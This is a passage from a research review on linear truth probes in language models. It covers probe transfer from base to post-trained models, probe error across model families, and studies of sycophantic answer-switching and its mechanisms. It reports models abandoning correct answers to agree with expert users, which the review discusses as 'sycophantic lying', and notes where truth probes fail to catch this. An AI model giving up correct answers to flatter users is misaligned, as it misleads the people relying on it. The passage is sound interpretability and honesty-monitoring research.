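On the Instruct model, the base model's probe averaged 93.2% and the Instruct model's own probe averaged 92.7%, so the base model's probe could still have been used after post-training. Swapping probes with the fine-tuned version and between versions of Mistral-7B gave similar results.

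The directions also worked for steering in the other model. Du and colleagues measured how far steering moved the model's label towards the opposite extreme. For false statements, the intervention effect is

$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{\tilde{P}^{-} - P^{-}}{1 - P^{-}}$$

where $P^{-}$ is the average probability of TRUE minus that of FALSE, and $\tilde{P}^{-}$ is the same difference after steering. If steering raises the difference from −0.6 to 0.84, the effect is 0.9. This is a stricter scale than the one Marks and Tegmark used, because a score of 1 requires the model to put all its probability on TRUE. Over the six topics, the Instruct model's own direction had an average effect of 0.76, and the base model's direction had an average effect of 0.78.

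A direction for refusing harmful requests did not transfer in this way. The Instruct model refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction from the activations lowered this to 1%, but removing the base model's refusal direction lowered it only to 95%. Directions therefore do not always transfer from a base model to its descendants, which makes the result for truth more informative.

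The main weakness is that the direction is taken from a token at the end of the prompt, where the model is about to write TRUE or FALSE, so it may represent the coming answer. All three models saw the same kind of examples, and a direction for writing TRUE could easily survive post-training. Poulis and colleagues found that adding "Answer:" to a prompt rotated the truth direction by almost 90 degrees, so the position matters. The experiment is good evidence that post-training preserves how the model turns a judgement into a label, but weaker evidence about how the model represents a statement it hasn't been asked to judge.

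Du and colleagues also copied activations for individual statements from one model to another. Copying from the base model to the post-trained models almost always had the intended effect, but copying in the other direction often failed. They conclude that post-training keeps the base model's representations of facts and adds new ones. A probe trained on the base model could therefore work well after post-training and still miss something that post-training added.

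None of this explains why calibration gets worse. Entropy neurons, which are in the last layer, make the model more or less confident without changing which token it ranks first, much as changing the temperature does. Du and colleagues found that largely the same neurons played this role before and after post-training, so the worse calibration must come from something other than a change in these neurons.

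### Lower probe error after fine-tuning

A swapped probe shows whether the old direction still works. To find out whether truth has become easier to read overall, researchers have to fit a new probe to each model. Wu and Wei did this for OLMo-3, using their statements from Wikidata and a linear probe on the last token. Probe error is again 1 minus AUROC:

| Model | Labelled statements | Error, base | Error, post-trained |
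|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B | 1,000 | 0.21 | 0.14–0.16 |
| OLMo-3 7B | 1,000,000 | 0.111 | 0.096 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 1,000 | 0.15 | 0.10–0.11 |
| OLMo-3 32B | 1,000,000 | 0.072 | 0.062 |

With a million labels, the error fell by about 14% at both sizes. The errors after supervised fine-tuning, after DPO and at the end of post-training were within 0.002 of one another, so the gain came from supervised fine-tuning. With 1,000 labels, DPO lowered the error further in the 7B model, from 0.16 to 0.14, but not in the 32B model.

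The gain was larger with few labels, roughly a quarter to a third. A probe trained on only 1,000 examples has to find the truth direction in activations with thousands of dimensions, which is easier if truth accounts for more of the variation. Post-training therefore seems to have done more to make truth prominent in the activations than to add new information.

The Qwen2.5 models show the same pattern. At all seven sizes, a probe trained on 100,000 labels had 60% to 87% as much error on the post-trained version as on the base version. The fitted curves suggest that a probe needs about 280 labels to get halfway from guessing to its lowest error in a base model with one billion parameters, and about 16 in a post-trained model of that size. The figure of 16 is an extrapolation, since Wu and Wei didn't test fewer than 32 labels.

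Two newer models are possible exceptions. The post-trained Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B had errors of 0.036 and 0.037, slightly above the 0.032 that Wu and Wei expect for a Qwen3.5 base model of that size. But they extrapolated that figure from base models with at most 9 billion parameters, and individual base models can differ from their family's trend line by as much as 0.018, so the difference is too small to show that post-training made truth harder to read.

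Learning more facts is a less likely explanation for the fall in error here than during pretraining, because instruction data probably doesn't teach a model many obscure facts from Wikidata. Familiarity with the chat format is a more serious alternative explanation, as it was for midtraining, because the error fell during supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model this format.

The Llama results are only weak evidence of a gain outside the chat format. The base model's probe was on average 3.7 points more accurate on the Instruct model's activations than on the base model's, and most of this difference came from cities. Accuracy depends on the probe's threshold as well as its direction, so a general shift in the activations could have raised accuracy without separating true statements from false ones any better.

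### Truth types and sycophantic answers

Plain factual statements may be the easiest case. Ying and colleagues tested several types of truth, with activations taken from the assistant's side of a conversation:

| Type | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. | A triangle has four sides. |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes. | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes. |
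| Logical | 99 < 100 | 99 < 90 |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly. | Peter Pan cannot fly. |
| Ethical | Telling a jury the correct information is not wrong. | Telling a jury the correct information is wrong. |

Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 1,200 statements for each of the first four types. The ethical examples came from an existing dataset.

They also collected cases in which a model gave up its own answer to agree with a user:

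1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question, mostly from science or medicine, and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a biography of an expert user who favours a different answer. One biography describes a physics professor at Stanford.
3. If the model switches to the user's answer, count this as a sycophantic lie.
4. Pair it with a case that has the same question and biography, but in which the user favours the model's original answer.

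The pairs are a good control because the model agrees with the user in both halves, so a probe can't separate the halves by detecting agreement. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct switched its answer in only 8.5% of cases, more often when it was less confident or its original answer was wrong. The results hardly changed when Ying and colleagues kept only questions that the model had originally answered correctly, so the model's errors don't explain the results.

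Probes fitted to all the truth types except ethics had an AUROC of 0.74 on the sycophantic answers in both the 8B and 70B Llama base models. In the post-trained chat models, the AUROC was 0.59 at 8B and 0.62 at 70B. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, so the probes' advantage over guessing fell by more than 60% at 8B and by half at 70B. A 3B model showed the same pattern.

Even in the base models, 0.74 is too low for reliable detection. The comparison is also inexact, since a base model reading such a conversation has little reason to treat the assistant's false answer as its own lie. Its task is closer to spotting a false answer in someone else's transcript.

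The result is less robust in other models. In Qwen2.5 with 7 and 14 billion parameters, the gap between base and chat models appeared only after Ying and colleagues regularized the probe's weights much more strongly. The finding that post-training separates sycophancy from other falsehoods therefore depends partly on how one fits the probe.

In another test, Ying and colleagues told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. They counted its true statements as lies because these violated the user's expectations. A probe that followed literal truth would rank these examples backwards, with an AUROC near 0, while one that followed their definition of honesty would score close to 1. The probes scored about 0.55 on these examples and on the sycophantic ones. Telling the model to play a liar evidently disrupts the factual truth direction too, at least in a chat model.

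### How the findings fit together

Plain facts can become easier to read while a probe fitted to them gets worse at detecting sycophancy. In this invented example, only two numbers in each activation matter. The table gives the average activation for true answers minus the average for false ones:

| Model | Difference for plain facts | Difference for sycophantic answers |
|---|---|---|
| Base | (2, 0) | (0.9, 2.5) |
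| Chat | (2.5, 0) | (0.4, 3) |

A probe fitted to plain facts uses the direction $(1, 0)$ in both models, so it transfers from base to chat, as Du and colleagues found. A probe fitted to both kinds of answer might use $(1, 1)$. If individual answers vary around their averages normally and independently, with a standard deviation of 1 in each number, a probe with direction $w$ has

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{w \cdot d}{\sqrt{2}\,\lVert w \rVert}\right)$$

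where $d$ is the difference from the table and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Probe fitted to | Tested on | AUROC, base | AUROC, chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain facts | Plain facts | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Plain facts | Sycophantic answers | 0.74 | 0.61 |
| Both | Plain facts | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Both | Sycophantic answers | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The facts are easier to separate in the chat model, as Wu and Wei found, because the difference in the first number has grown. Sycophantic answers now differ mainly in the second number, which the facts probe doesn't use. The joint probe uses both numbers, so it still detects them, but it scores lower on plain facts as a result. Real activations have far more dimensions, which makes it easier to find a direction that works for every type. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, the joint probe did about as well on each type as the best probe fitted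 to a single type.

A joint probe can succeed by adding up unrelated features, as $(1, 1)$ does here. Ying and colleagues looked for both general and type-specific directions by fitting a joint probe, removing its direction from the activations, and repeating this several times. The first direction was 85% accurate on logical statements and 100% accurate on a test involving insider trading. After they removed the shared directions, a probe fitted to a single type still worked on that type but did little better than chance on the others.

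This is convincing evidence for type-specific directions. The evidence for a general direction is weaker because Ying and colleagues fitted every candidate to all the types, leaving no new type to test it on.

### Why the general direction steers poorly

Ying and colleagues steered Llama-8B on 1,024 factual questions. They paired each right answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name, and measured the right answer's log probability minus the wrong one's. Most of the type-specific directions raised this difference, by 0.05 on average, while the general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects are small, multiplying the odds of the right answer against the wrong one by about 1.05 and 0.93.

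One explanation is that the general direction includes features unrelated to factual questions. In the invented example, steering along $(1, 1)$ changes the number for sycophancy as much as the number for facts. This fits the finding that the direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. Ying and colleagues also suggest that the model may use only the specific directions, and that the general one is a combination that a probe can read.

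The test favoured directions fitted to factual statements, because all the questions were factual. A general direction might do better at something the test didn't measure, such as stopping a model from agreeing with a user's mistake.

The large steering effects don't contradict this result, because Du and colleagues steered the model's choice between the labels TRUE and FALSE, whereas Ying and colleagues measured which answer the model would give to a question.

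### Lying or being persuaded

Ying and colleagues suggest that the change in geometry may help explain why post-trained models are more sycophantic than base models. This is possible, but they found only that the two changes occur together and did not show that one causes the other. Their term "sycophantic lying" is accurate only if the model still holds its original view when it agrees with the user.

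The model may instead have changed its view. A student who is unsure of an answer might reasonably defer to a Stanford professor, and the chat model was more likely to switch answers when it was less confident. If it was persuaded, a truth probe that rated its new answer as true would be reading its view correctly. The low AUROC would then mean that the probe failed to detect falsehood, but not that it failed to detect lying.

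A probe fitted to the sycophancy data separated the two kinds of answer with an AUROC above 0.95, so the chat model's activations still differ between them. But the probe could be detecting a conflict between the user's opinion and the answer the model would otherwise give, and the activations might encode that conflict without representing the final answer as false.

Instruction tuning may make models more likely to accept what the prompt asserts. Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) studied this in OLMo-7B and its instruction-tuned version in *Truth-value judgment in language models*. Their prompts labelled a statement such as "New York is located in the northern hemisphere" as correct or incorrect, then gave a conclusion that depended on it. They fitted probes to the conclusions alone and checked how the label on the earlier statement affected the probes' output for the conclusion.

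Suppose the probe gives the conclusion a 50% chance of being true on its own and 80% when the prompt labels the supporting statement correct. If the model relies on its stored knowledge of geography, the probability should stay near 80% even when the prompt labels the statement incorrect. If it relies on the label, the probability should fall to 50% or lower. In the later layers, the label made more difference in the instruction-tuned model than in the base model. Schouten and colleagues infer that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to represent earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with its own evaluation.

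That would support the idea that the chat model is persuaded, but the evidence comes from a single pair of models. The probes were also noisy. In Llama-2-7B, random characters often moved the same kind of probe about as much as the supporting statement they replaced.

In *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) traced what happens in a model when a user states a wrong opinion. They chose questions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct answered correctly by itself but wrongly after a user wrote something like "I believe the answer is (B)". They then copied activations from the run without the opinion into the run with it, one layer at a time, to see at which layers this restored the right answer.

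The user's opinion began to influence the activations at the last token around layer 12, but the model's answer did not settle until layer 17. A small set of attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, carried the opinion in the earlier layers. Disabling them removed most of the sycophancy and hardly affected accuracy on questions without an opinion. Eight of the ten most important heads were the same when the user described the wrong answer without using any of its words, so these heads do more than copy a letter from the prompt. If such heads matter only when the user states a view, this might also explain why Sahoo found almost no change in calibration on questions without one.

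Another set of heads, in later layers, retrieved the answer. These heads carried the right answer when the user gave no opinion, but the user's answer when the user gave one. The opinion therefore seems to redirect the model's search for an answer before the model settles on one. This fits persuasion better than a late decision to hide the right answer, although the model could still represent the right answer elsewhere.

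The mechanism differed when the user only expressed doubt, as in "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Of the ten most important early heads, only four were the same as when the user proposed an answer. Several heads specific to this kind of pushback carried the model's original, correct answer as the model switched away from it. Chen and colleagues conclude that these heads suppress the right answer. This looks more like a model overriding an answer it had computed, though the heads could also have read that answer from the model's previous message.

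These findings come from instruction-tuned models, but post-training may not have created the mechanism. People often defer to experts and change their answers when someone doubts them, so a base model would also need to represent a speaker's opinion to predict how a conversation continues.
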